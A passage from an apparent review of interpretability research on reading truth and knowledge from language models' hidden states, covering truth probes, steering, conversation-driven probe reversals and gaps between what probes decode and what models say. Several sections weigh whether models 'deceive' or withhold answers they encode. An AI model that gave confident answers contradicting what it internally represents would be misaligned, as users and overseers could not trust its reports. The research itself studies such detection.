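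The result is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Suppose (with invented numbers) that it averages 0.4 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and that adding the direction raises the latter to 0.2. The effect is then 0.8 ÷ 1.0 = 0.8. An effect of 1 would mean that the model labels false statements as true just as confidently as it does real truths. To turn true statements into false ones, they subtracted the direction instead. For the model with 13 billion weights, the effects included:

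| Source of the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| City statements and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Logistic regression is the standard way to train a linear probe. Probes trained this way classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as probes based on averages, but moving hidden states along the logistic regression direction had much less effect. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the probe's direction.

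The direction in the third row came from text with no factual claims, whose last word was either the model's top prediction or its hundredth choice. Still, it changed the answers nearly as well one way, perhaps because the true statements in the Spanish set also tended to be the probable ones (a correlation of 0.95). After "not", the most probable next word can make a statement false. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some statements of this kind, so truth probes detect more than how probable the text is.

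These experiments come closer to meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use than probing alone does. But the model's task was to label statements as true or false, which is where a truth direction should matter most. The model might not rely on that direction when it recommends an umbrella or writes a paragraph about Toronto.

### More capable models and harder statements

Levinstein and Herrmann blamed the failure on negated sentences on the probes. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the fault was largely in the models. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of the same statements, in eight Llama models:

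| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained to follow instructions | 6 of 6 |

For the three smaller models, the versions with further training gave the same counts. In the more capable models, the type of probe made little difference. This fits Marks and Tegmark's earlier finding that "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in a 13-billion-weight model but in a shared direction in a 70-billion-weight one. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, a lenient standard, and all eight models came from one family.

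They also checked whether the pattern came from the probes themselves rather than the model. When they replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the pattern must come from training. Probes can also help somewhat in picking out correct answers. The same model's answers to trivia questions were right 55% of the time, and the answers that a probe scored as true were right 64% of the time.

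A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer of the model it reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes for simple statements about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 they misclassified almost every negated statement, and they started to get negations right only in the middle layers.

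At layer 7, the direction that depends on polarity accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general truth direction for about 10%. Because the polarity-dependent direction was larger, a probe trained on affirmative sentences should swap true and false on negated ones, and it did. At layer 12, which Bürger and his co-authors had studied, each direction accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-part structure is a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

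They also tested harder statements. A probe for simple facts about cities worked on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on those counting statements reached 0.82, so the hidden states held some information about their truth, but along a different direction. Similarly, probes did well on arithmetic such as "37 + 15 = 52" but poorly on equations with two or three operations.

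A low score on the hardest equations may just mean that the model hadn't computed the answer. Checking (37 + 15) ÷ (12 − 8) = 13 takes several steps, and the model couldn't write any of them down. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' answers, so their experiment can't show whether the truth direction fails on hard statements or the model hadn't computed whether they were true.

Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the direction. For simple facts, the new direction was almost at right angles to the original, and in some layers a probe trained without the question did much worse when it was added. However, adding the question made probes trained on arithmetic work better on facts about cities. These results count against uniformity, another of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, because each probe works only with a particular layer,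 prompt and level of difficulty. But all of these models were much smaller than the largest systems in use in 2026, and Bao and colleagues' results suggest that larger models may be more uniform.

### Truth directions over a long conversation

Most probing experiments use single sentences, but people have long conversations with chatbots. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a truth direction still separates true answers from false ones over a conversation in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?". They added each possible answer in turn, read the hidden state at the answer, and subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one. The difference should be positive if the direction tracks facts.

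In one simple test, a user announced that it was opposite day, and the conversation continued with a few deliberately wrong answers. The model's accuracy on general questions dropped from 99% to 12%, and the probe's scores also reversed. The probe may therefore have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues trained new probes on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, which could succeed only by tracking the facts in both.

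Even the new probes reversed in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues took two conversations from elsewhere and presented them to Gemma as though it had taken part. In one, the model appeared to discuss its own consciousness, and in the other it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. By the end, the probes' scores for general science questions had changed little, but their scores for questions on the topic of the conversation had turned negative. Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras also fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95%.

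The chakra conversation mostly avoids disputes over the right answers to questions about a model's consciousness. The effect was also much weaker after a science-fiction story that the model had supposedly written at a user's request, so whether the model is presented as the speaker seems to matter more than whether the text contains false claims. Some misleading text doesn't have this effect. When Bao and colleagues put three wrong answers among five examples before exam questions, their probes did about as well as when every example was correct.

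Because the probe's scores changed along with the answers, the model doesn't seem to have been merely pretending to agree. Another experiment makes it less plausible that the conversation changed the model's beliefs. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was, and people don't usually change their minds every time someone else speaks. Lampinen and colleagues think the direction reflects the role the model is playing, much as other probes picked up Alice's opinion. The model may also keep a steadier assessment elsewhere in its hidden states that these probes didn't find.

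The changes were weaker in a 12-billion-weight version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-weight one. In larger models, truth directions may therefore carry over better between types of sentence but less well over the course of a conversation. Changing hidden states along a fixed direction could have opposite effects at different points in one conversation. However, the study covered few conversations, and Lampinen and colleagues could not rule out that asking the question changed the role the model was playing.

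### Truth and what people commonly assert

The best of these results show that hidden states contain information that separates many true statements from false ones, in a form that is easy to extract and that the model can use. They don't show that the information is about truth. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better data can exclude some of the properties that coincide with truth, such as being widely accepted, but not all of them, because researchers can train only on statements they can label with confidence. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from common belief, and Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture a mixture of the two.

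Popular misconceptions would make a better test. If a probe gave a low score to the claim that lightning never strikes the same place twice, it would not simply be tracking what people often say, though it could still be tracking the content of encyclopedias, which correct the myth.

Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might fail to identify a model's beliefs, because beliefs can be false. Suppose a model has learned from a bad source that a river is in Peru, when it is in Chile, and plans every trip there accordingly. A probe for belief should score "The river is in Peru" as true. If the probe were trained on correct labels, that score would be an error, and training would adjust the probe to avoid it.

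Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a man who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of his uncle's tips, which are always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the shares he buys show that he doesn't believe them. A probe's output can likewise be accurate without being the model's credence. Contrast-Consistent Search makes this problem worse because its loss favors extreme answers. If a model's credences in a statement and its negation were 0.6 and 0.4, the probe would get a lower loss by outputting 0.99 and 0.01.

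Some statements also have no clear truth value. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example "France is hexagonal", which roughly describes the country's shape on a map but is false as a statement of geometry. A probe with only two categories still has to give it a score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.5, the model might be unsure, the statement might be neither true nor false, or the hidden state might be unlike anything in the probe's training data. Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad objected to the two-category design in 2025 and proposed probes with more categories. A third category could help with "France is hexagonal", but researchers would still have to decide which statements belong in it.

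## Comparing what can be read inside a model with what it says

Researchers can get an answer from a model by asking it a question and reading the output, or by training a probe to extract the answer from its hidden states. The probe tends to be right more often. Some researchers have concluded from this that models know things they don't say, or even that they lie, but a probe can also be more accurate for mundane reasons.

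### Three kinds of disagreement

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, made one of the first careful comparisons, using two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In their opening example, a model gives a high probability to "yes" as the answer to "Is Sting a police officer?", presumably because Sting sang in a band called the Police. A linear probe on its hidden states favours "no". Across three sets of questions, GPT-J and its probes scored as follows:

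| Questions | GPT-J's answers | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True and false claims (CREAK) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probes were also better calibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster who is 70% confident is right about 70% of the time. The probes came close to this on all three sets, but GPT-J's own probabilities came close only on the science questions. Liu and colleagues argue that better calibration explains much of the probes' advantage. To show how, they sort the disagreements into three classes, which can be illustrated with invented numbers for the question about Sting.

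In confabulation, the model is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. Suppose the correct answer is "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 95% while the probe gives "no" 55%. The probe is scored as correct, but it is close to guessing. On 100 such questions, a well-calibrated probe would get about 55 right, which can beat an overconfident model even if the model contains little knowledge for the probe to find.

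In what Liu and colleagues call "deception", the model and the probe are both confident, but only the probe is right. For example, the correct answer might be "no", with the model giving "yes" a probability of 95% and the probe giving "no" 95%. They put the word in quotation marks because they don't mean to imply that the model has any intention. Human deception involves thinking about what someone else believes, so a clear case of this kind is not enough to count as a lie.

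Heterogeneity means that the probe and the model are reliable on different parts of a question set. For example, the probe might be reliable about musicians but unsure about chemistry, while the model answers chemistry questions well and gets the musicians wrong. The probe then does better overall if the test contains more questions about musicians. The last column of the table is evidence for heterogeneity. It shows the results of a weighted average of the probe's probabilities and the model's, which did better than the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and question set. The model's answers therefore drew on information that the probe had missed.

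On the web and science questions, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. Only the true and false claims produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors on them. GPT-J's answers on those claims were no better than chance, and Liu and colleagues think that a better prompt would probably have changed the results, especially on that set. So the best evidence that a model was confidently giving wrong answers to questions it could have got right came from the test where the prompt probably worked worst.

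### Knowledge as the ranking of answers

Checking one answer per question is a crude test of what a model knows. The answer may change with the wording of the question or with the luck of sampling, and a model that says "Canberra" might still rate "the city of Canberra" below "Sydney". Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define a model's knowledge of a fact by how it ranks many possible answers:

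knowledge of a fact = pairs ranked correctly ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is, and the candidates are two right answers, "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra", and five wrong ones. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 2 × 5 = 10 pairs. The model's probabilities might rank the candidates in this order: Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, the city of Canberra, Perth, Brisbane, Hobart. "Canberra" is above four wrong answers and "the city of Canberra" is above three, so the right answer ranks higher in 7 of the 10 pairs and the score is 0.7. Gekhman and colleagues call this external knowledge because it uses only probabilities that the model outputs. If a probe on the hidden states ranks both right answers above all five wrong ones, the model's internal knowledge score is 1.

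Hidden knowledge is the amount by which the internal knowledge score exceeds the external one, here 0.3, or 43% of the external score of 0.7. The full definition averages over many facts and different wordings of each question. It also requires the internal score to exceed every possible external score by more than chance variation would explain.

Only the order of the answers counts, so a probe can't score better merely by being less overconfident. Halving all its scores, for example, would not change the order of any pair. One of the main explanations that Liu and colleagues gave for the advantage of probes therefore can't apply here.

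Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores. One is the probability that the model would write the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Another adjusts that figure for the answer's length. For the third, they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and took the probability of its choosing "correct". One of their real cases is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", which they put to Gemma 2 9B. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name:

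| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | almost 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

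The probe's ranking is perfect, so by this definition the model fully knows who makes the bus, but it would be a stretch to say that the model believes it. If we read the probe's scores as credences, the model would give "Volvo Buses" slightly less than an even chance of being right, and "Volvo" almost no chance. Both answers count as right, so such different credences would also do badly on Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition. A ranking shows which answers the hidden states favour over others, and a model could favour one without taking any of them to be true.

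### Right answers that models almost never give

The study covered three models of 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) and about 1,700 questions on who wrote a book, whom someone is married to, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model grade them. For 64% of questions, the model hadn't produced the right answer as worded in their database, so they added it.

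Internal knowledge was higher than external knowledge for every model on every subject. The average relative gap was 40%, measured against the best of the three external scores. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never gave the right answer, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one. That share fell to 7.2% when the model's probability of writing the right answer also had to be below 1%. This would rarely happen by chance, since the questions about spouses had more than 200 different candidate answers on average.

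Gekhman and colleagues then used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, to see whether hidden knowledge could make the models more accurate. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 21.2% |
| Most frequent of the 1,000 answers | 22.0% |
| Most probable of the 1,000 answers | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
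| Highest probe score, after adding the right answer if it was missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the 1,000 answers | 44.3% |

Choosing answers by the probe improved accuracy by 2.5 percentage points (12% in relative terms), while choosing the most probable sampled answer would have improved it by 1.1 points. The samples included a right answer for about 44% of questions, but the probe chose a wrong one in nearly half of those cases. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that in some of these cases the model had only guessed the right answer. The much larger rise to 32.0% requires someone to supply the right answer, so it measures what the models fail to generate and isn't a usable improvement.

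Models with larger ranking gaps also didn't necessarily gain more accuracy from the probe. Gemma had the largest gap, but its accuracy rose only from 22.7% to 23.7%, while Llama had the smallest gap and its accuracy rose from 22.1% to 25.4%. Most of the pairs that make up the ranking score don't involve the top answer, so a probe can rank the lower answers much better than the model's probabilities do without often changing which answer comes first.

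### How much the probe's training contributes

The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, whereas the external scores involved no training. Some of the gap might therefore come from what the probe learned rather than what the model stored.

Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that also appeared in the test, and made sure that no test question about a marriage was a training question with the spouses swapped. They trained the probe mostly on questions the model could already answer, pairing its right answer with a wrong one it had produced when they made its sampling more random. Increasing the number of training questions from 1,000 to 2,000 made little difference. A probe trained on other people's marriages can't have learned whom a particular singer married, so if it relies on that fact to pick out the right spouse, the fact must come from the model.

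It could still have learned what right answers tend to look like. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, ran a check that shows how much this can matter. They studied how well models recognise what a request calls for, which an AI agent has to work out before it chooses a tool. Each request had three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change anything in the world. Adding a tip to a restaurant bill and entering the total in an expense report, for instance, needs no outside information but does need calculation and does change something. An answer counted as correct only if all three labels were right. Choo and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the text of the requests, with the same 1,600 labelled examples as the probes:

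| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked for the labels | 68.0% | – |
| Classifier using words and two-word phrases | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Classifier using character sequences as well | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Probe on Llama's hidden states | 94.0% | 60.5% |

The probe scores 26 points higher than the model's own labels, but a text classifier with no access to the model scores about 18 points higher than those labels. Three other models gave similar results, with probes at 92.5% to 94.8% and the models' own labels at 54% to 69%. The hidden states seem to add information, because the probes did much better than the text classifiers on requests with misleading wording. One such request mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live data, but the request already contains the figure it asks for.

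The labels also follow conventions that a model might not share. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user plainly means to book one. The probe could learn such conventions from 1,600 examples, while the models had written definitions and four examples. When Llama only had to judge whether a request would change anything, it was right 98.0% of the time, close to the probe's 99.2%. The gap was largest for outside information, where Llama was right 78.8% of the time and the probe 97.3%. The right label there depends on what counts as already available to the model.

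Gekhman and colleagues do not report comparing their probe with a classifier that reads only the text. The right answers in their training data exactly matched a name in the database, and the wrong ones came from unusually random sampling. A probe might therefore learn to give higher scores to names that look like database entries, which would favour the right answers that the models never gave, since those came from the same database. It might also learn that Japanese singers tend to marry people with Japanese names. Neither pattern would be hidden knowledge of the particular fact. This objection applies less to the small gain in the earlier table from choosing among the model's own answers, since no database answers were added to that list.

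Researchers can also train the model's output, as Liu and colleagues did by training GPT2-XL further on correct answers to questions. Its answers then beat those of a probe on the original model by 6.9% on the science questions and 4.0% on the true and false claims, though the probe stayed 1.7% ahead on the web questions. If a little training lets the model give the answers itself, the earlier gap may be due more to how researchers were asking than to anything the model withheld. Nobody has yet run this comparison on Gekhman and colleagues' questions, where it would probably be most useful.

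### Recognition and recall

A probe is given the answer "Volvo Buses" to score, but a model answering the question has to produce it. People also find it harder to recall an answer than to recognize it. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may pick it out at once from a list of four cities. Gekhman and colleagues compare the model's failure to produce some answers in 1,000 attempts to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people can't retrieve a word they know.

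Psychologists have also studied the feeling of knowing, a person's sense that an answer they can't recall is in their memory. In 1965 Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions and, when they couldn't answer, had them judge whether they would recognise the answer. A multiple-choice test afterwards showed that their judgements were better than chance. But the feeling can mislead people. In 1992 Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter found that people tended to feel they knew the answer to an arithmetic problem when they had practised with the same numbers but a different operation. The feeling seemed to come from familiarity with the question rather than memory of the answer.

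Ranking candidate answers is closer to Hart's multiple-choice test than to the feeling of knowing, which comes before anyone supplies an answer. Gekhman and colleagues tried to keep their probe from detecting anything like that feeling by training it on both a right and a wrong answer to each question. If they had trained it on whatever answers the model gave, the right answers would mostly have belonged to questions the model knew, and the wrong ones to questions it didn't. The probe could then have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer at all.

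The difference between recognising and producing an answer can't explain the 40% gap. The best external score for every model and subject was the probability that the model would call a proposed answer correct, and to compute it the model is given the answer, just as the probe is. Llama did especially well on this test, which is why its gap was only 14%.

It does explain much of what is surprising about the answers that the models never gave. Gemma had almost no chance of writing "Volvo Buses", but when asked whether that answer was correct, it gave a probability of 0.98. It gave the wrong answer "BMW Group" the same score, so the probe still separated the candidates better. But information isn't hidden in any strong sense if it affects what a model says in response to a different question. Gekhman and colleagues don't report how often the models would have judged the other answers they never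 gave to be correct.

In planning problems, models can be much better at recognizing a correct answer than at producing one. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles such as delivering packages by truck and plane. One task was to name an action that could never become possible, such as unloading a plane in a place without an airport. When the models could reason before answering, they were right 69% of the time if they chose from four options, but only 3% of the time if they had to find such an action themselves. A multiple-choice test would therefore greatly overstate their ability to find these actions unaided.

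Huang and colleagues also compared probes with the models' stated judgements of whether a proposed answer was valid, so that both only had to recognise a valid answer. The probes were right 66% of the time and the stated judgements 50%. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the stated judgement was wrong, which the study classes as a failure to express what the hidden states contain.

That figure is almost exactly what we would expect if the probe's accuracy had nothing to do with the model's. The model's judgements were right half the time in a two-way choice, about as good as tossing a coin, so we would expect the probe to be right and the model wrong in 0.66 × 0.50 = 33% of cases. The hidden states did contain useful information on some tasks, especially on what changes after an action, where the probes reached 88%. On two of the hardest tasks, including finding the impossible action,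 the probes reached only about 58%, so they found little that the models could have expressed.

A later experiment in the same study gave a model a list of the facts that could become true in each puzzle or, for the task about impossible actions, a list of the actions that could become possible. This corrected 12% of the model's wrong answers where the probe had been right and 14% where the probe had also been wrong, a difference that chance could easily explain. If the probe had been finding answers that were nearly ready for the model to use, one might have expected the list to help more often where the probe had been right.

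### When a different way of asking closes the gap

The largest gap in the 2026 studies is on questions about cause and effect. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested eight models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on 80 questions whose prompts contradict common sense, for instance by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes gave the answer that followed from the prompt at least about 97% of the time, but the models gave it in their yes-or-no answers only 35% to 53% of the time. The gap didn't shrink in larger models. Ding and Zhang trained the probe only on questions that agreed with common sense, so training on the unusual cases can't explain the result.

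They describe the models as falling back on common sense when they answer, but an accuracy of about one half means that this happened in only about half the cases. When it did happen, the answer was arguably a better guide than the hidden states to what the model believes. A model can keep track of the stipulation about smoking without believing it, as with the novel in which Lyon is the capital. The hidden states may simply represent what the prompt stipulates, even when the answer is inconsistent with it.

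The gap also depended heavily on the answer format. In a comparison of several formats, Qwen2.5 7B was right 26% of the time when it had to say yes or no to whether one thing caused another, but 99% of the time when it had to choose between A and B, with each option showing the direction of cause as an arrow. The model could therefore express the direction, and something about the yes-or-no question lowered its accuracy.

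Ding and Zhang also wrote new items that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On these, Qwen2.5 14B answered every yes-or-no question correctly, and so did the probe, so there was no gap between them. Ding and Zhang rely on these items more than on the original 80 questions, because the right answers to those were partly tied to the question format. A probe fitted to one template was right on average only about 67% of the time on another, so some of the 97% may have come from the way the original questions were written.

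## Why some inner content never reaches the output

A probe can sometimes find the right answer in a model's middle layers even though the model gives a wrong one. The right answer may have had some support in the hidden states but scored lower than another token at the readout. Or the model may have held the information in a form that it can use but can't put into words. Researchers have studied both possibilities by changing hidden states and observing the effect on the output.

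### The readout as a contest between tokens

The readout has a vector for every token in the vocabulary, which in some models is the same as the token's input embedding. To get a token's logit, it multiplies the numbers in the final hidden state by the matching numbers in the token's vector and adds up the results. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, write this as the product of two factors:

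logit = projection of the final hidden state on the token's direction × length of the token's vector

The projection measures how far the hidden state extends in the token's direction, so it changes with the prompt. The length stays the same for every prompt. If the model always picks the token with the highest logit, it gives the right answer only when this margin is positive:

margin = logit of the right answer − logit of its strongest rival

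Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and "Canberra" and "Sydney" are one token each. The hidden state has a projection of 10 on the direction for "Canberra", and the vector for "Canberra" has a length of 1.2, so the logit for "Canberra" is 10 × 1.2 = 12. The logit for "Sydney" is 13, which is 1 higher, so "Sydney" is about 2.7 times as probable as "Canberra".

A researcher could now push the hidden state further in the direction of "Canberra". This also helps "Sydney" a little, because the vectors for the two cities point partly the same way. If the overlap is 0.2, each extra unit of projection adds 1.2 to the logit of "Canberra" and 0.2 to that of "Sydney":

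| Projection on "Canberra" | Logit of "Canberra" | Logit of "Sydney" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.00 | 13.00 | Sydney |
| 10.8 | 12.96 | 13.16 | Sydney |
| 11.5 | 13.80 | 13.30 | Canberra |

"Canberra" becomes the top-scoring answer once its projection exceeds 11. At 10.8, the hidden state strongly supports the right answer, but the model still outputs "Sydney".

Some tokens also start with an advantage. Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final hidden states over all their prompts and applied the readout to the average, which gives each token a baseline logit that doesn't depend on the question. Common tokens tended to have higher baselines, with a correlation of 0.50 to 0.57 between baseline and log token frequency. When a model answered wrongly, the winning token had a higher baseline than the right one in 67% to 82% of cases. Some of this is expected because the comparison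 is always with a token that won. Removing the direction associated with frequency put the right token first in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, so the advantage of common tokens explains few of the errors on its own.

### How often the right answer could be decoded

Ruscio and Thompson gave 500 factual questions to each of eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They counted a failure whenever some other word-like token had a higher logit than the first token of the correct answer. Each model failed on between 358 and 426 questions.

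They then searched the middle layers for the right token. It counted as decodable if it scored higher than up to eight decoys, which were the first tokens of answers to other questions of the same kind. They used three methods, plus a control:

| Method | Failures in which the right token was decodable |
|---|---|
| Readout applied directly to earlier layers | 23.2–41.8% |
| Readout applied after a trained correction for each layer | 33.3–42.5% |
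| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% |
| Same kind of probe, trained on random labels | 10.0–14.9% |

The last row is close to what guessing would achieve, since any given token out of nine would rank first by chance 11% of the time. The other methods do clearly better, but their results often differ on which answers are decodable. All three agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures. The test is also fairly easy, because the model's own wrong answer need not be among the decoys. "Canberra" could count as decodable by scoring higher than "Nairobi" and "Lima", even if "Sydney" scored higher still in the same layers.

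Ruscio and Thompson do not claim that a model knows an answer just because the answer can be decoded. They write that their measure "should not be interpreted as a belief state", partly because later layers may transform or suppress what an earlier layer contains.

### Forcing the right first token

They next tried the kind of push shown in the "Canberra" example. For each failure, they set the projection on the right answer to the level typical of the model's successful answers. This put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures, whereas a random push of the same size did so at most 0.6% of the time. Most of the remaining failures were like the middle row of the "Canberra" table, where the rival stays ahead. The edit worked less well in the smallest models of a newer Qwen family, with a success rate of 47% at 0.6 billion weights and 85% at 14 billion. (In an earlier version of the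 study, a coding error distorted the final hidden states, and Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn the claim that the edit hardly ever works in one of the eight models.)

This high success rate doesn't show that the models had the answers, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the direction of the push, and a push towards "Perth" could make the model answer "Perth". Ruscio and Thompson also paired decodable and undecodable failures with similar margins. The edit worked less often on the decodable ones in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, though chance could explain the difference in three of them. This may be partly because decodable answers tended to start nearer the target level and so got a smaller push. Still, these results don't suggest that the models were especially close to giving the decodable answers.

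Getting the first token right also left most of the full answers wrong. After the edit, the models began with the right token in 83% to 93% of the former failures but completed a correct answer in only 31% to 38%. The edit affects one step, and the later tokens depend on later hidden states. If the right answer is "George Orwell", a model that has to start with "George" may continue with "Eliot". Some of the correct completions may even be due to the first token serving as a hint, just as a quiz contestant who can't name an author may manage it when told that the first name is George.

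Changing a question's layout gives better evidence that a model had the answer. Ruscio and Thompson tried four layouts of each question, such as "Q:" instead of "Question:". Each model answered between 18 and 45 of the 500 questions correctly in one layout but failed in another. They then copied the hidden state from the successful run into the failing run about three-quarters of the way through the layers. This made the right token the model's top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied state came from a different question.

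By that depth, the successful run had built up support for the particular answer that the failing run lacked. The failing run selected the wrong answer at the readout, but the problem began earlier. Such cases are uncommon, making up 4% to 9% of the questions.

### An earlier attempt to bring out the truth

Researchers had tried some years earlier to make models say what their states encode. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) studied LLaMA 7B using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer's attention, to distinguish true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83% of the time. They reported a gap of 40 percentage points between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers, though a probe only has to judge a proposed answer and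 would be right about half the time by guessing.

To close the gap, they added a truth direction to the outputs of 48 heads at every token the model wrote. They used the same directions for every question, so their edit, unlike Ruscio and Thompson's, did not supply the answer. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the edit raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%.

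The score includes informativeness because a model can avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment", and stronger pushes did make that reply more common. The share of questions on which Alpaca gave the truthful option the highest probability rose much less, from 27.8% to 31.9%. So the intervention may have changed the kind of answer the model tends to write more than it brought out facts the model had been failing to state. When each method could use 5% of the questions, putting examples in LLaMA's prompt worked better than the intervention (49.5% against 43.5%).

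### Finding what a model is in a position to say

Most of what a hidden state contains is not a candidate for the next word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to find the part a model could put into words, either immediately or later in the text. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

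Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the mathematical term for a table that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For a given layer, they calculated how a small change to the hidden state at one position would shift the final hidden states at that position and every later one. They averaged these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts, then used the result to translate hidden states into words:

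lens scores = readout applied to (average effect × hidden state)

Averaging over texts separates what a model is generally disposed to say from effects specific to one text. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 in three texts. The average is 0.5, so the lens links that direction to "spider". A push in a second direction raises the logit by 1.2 in the first text but lowers it by 0.7 and 0.5 in the others. The average is 0, so the lens does not link this direction to "spider", even though it had the largest effect in any single text.

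Ruscio and Thompson's first method applies the readout directly to an earlier layer, which amounts to leaving out the average effect. This method and the Jacobian lens agree closely in the last few layers. The Jacobian lens also produces sensible words in somewhat earlier layers, though not in roughly the first third of the model.

The lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Usually only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of a hidden state that such a small set of directions can reproduce. Its contents are often neither words from the prompt nor the next word of the answer.

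### Report, control and reasoning

In a test of self-report, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, the lens showed "Soccer", which is what Claude said. When they replaced the "Soccer" component of the hidden states with an equally large one for "Rugby", Claude said "Rugby".

They also tested whether Claude could hold something in mind on request. They told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon". When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Without such an instruction, the concepts almost never appeared. A concept appeared less when they told Claude to ignore it than when they told Claude to think about it,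 but more than when they didn't mention it. With a blunter instruction not to think about something, the concept appeared in nearly every trial, similar to the trouble people have when told not to think about a white bear.

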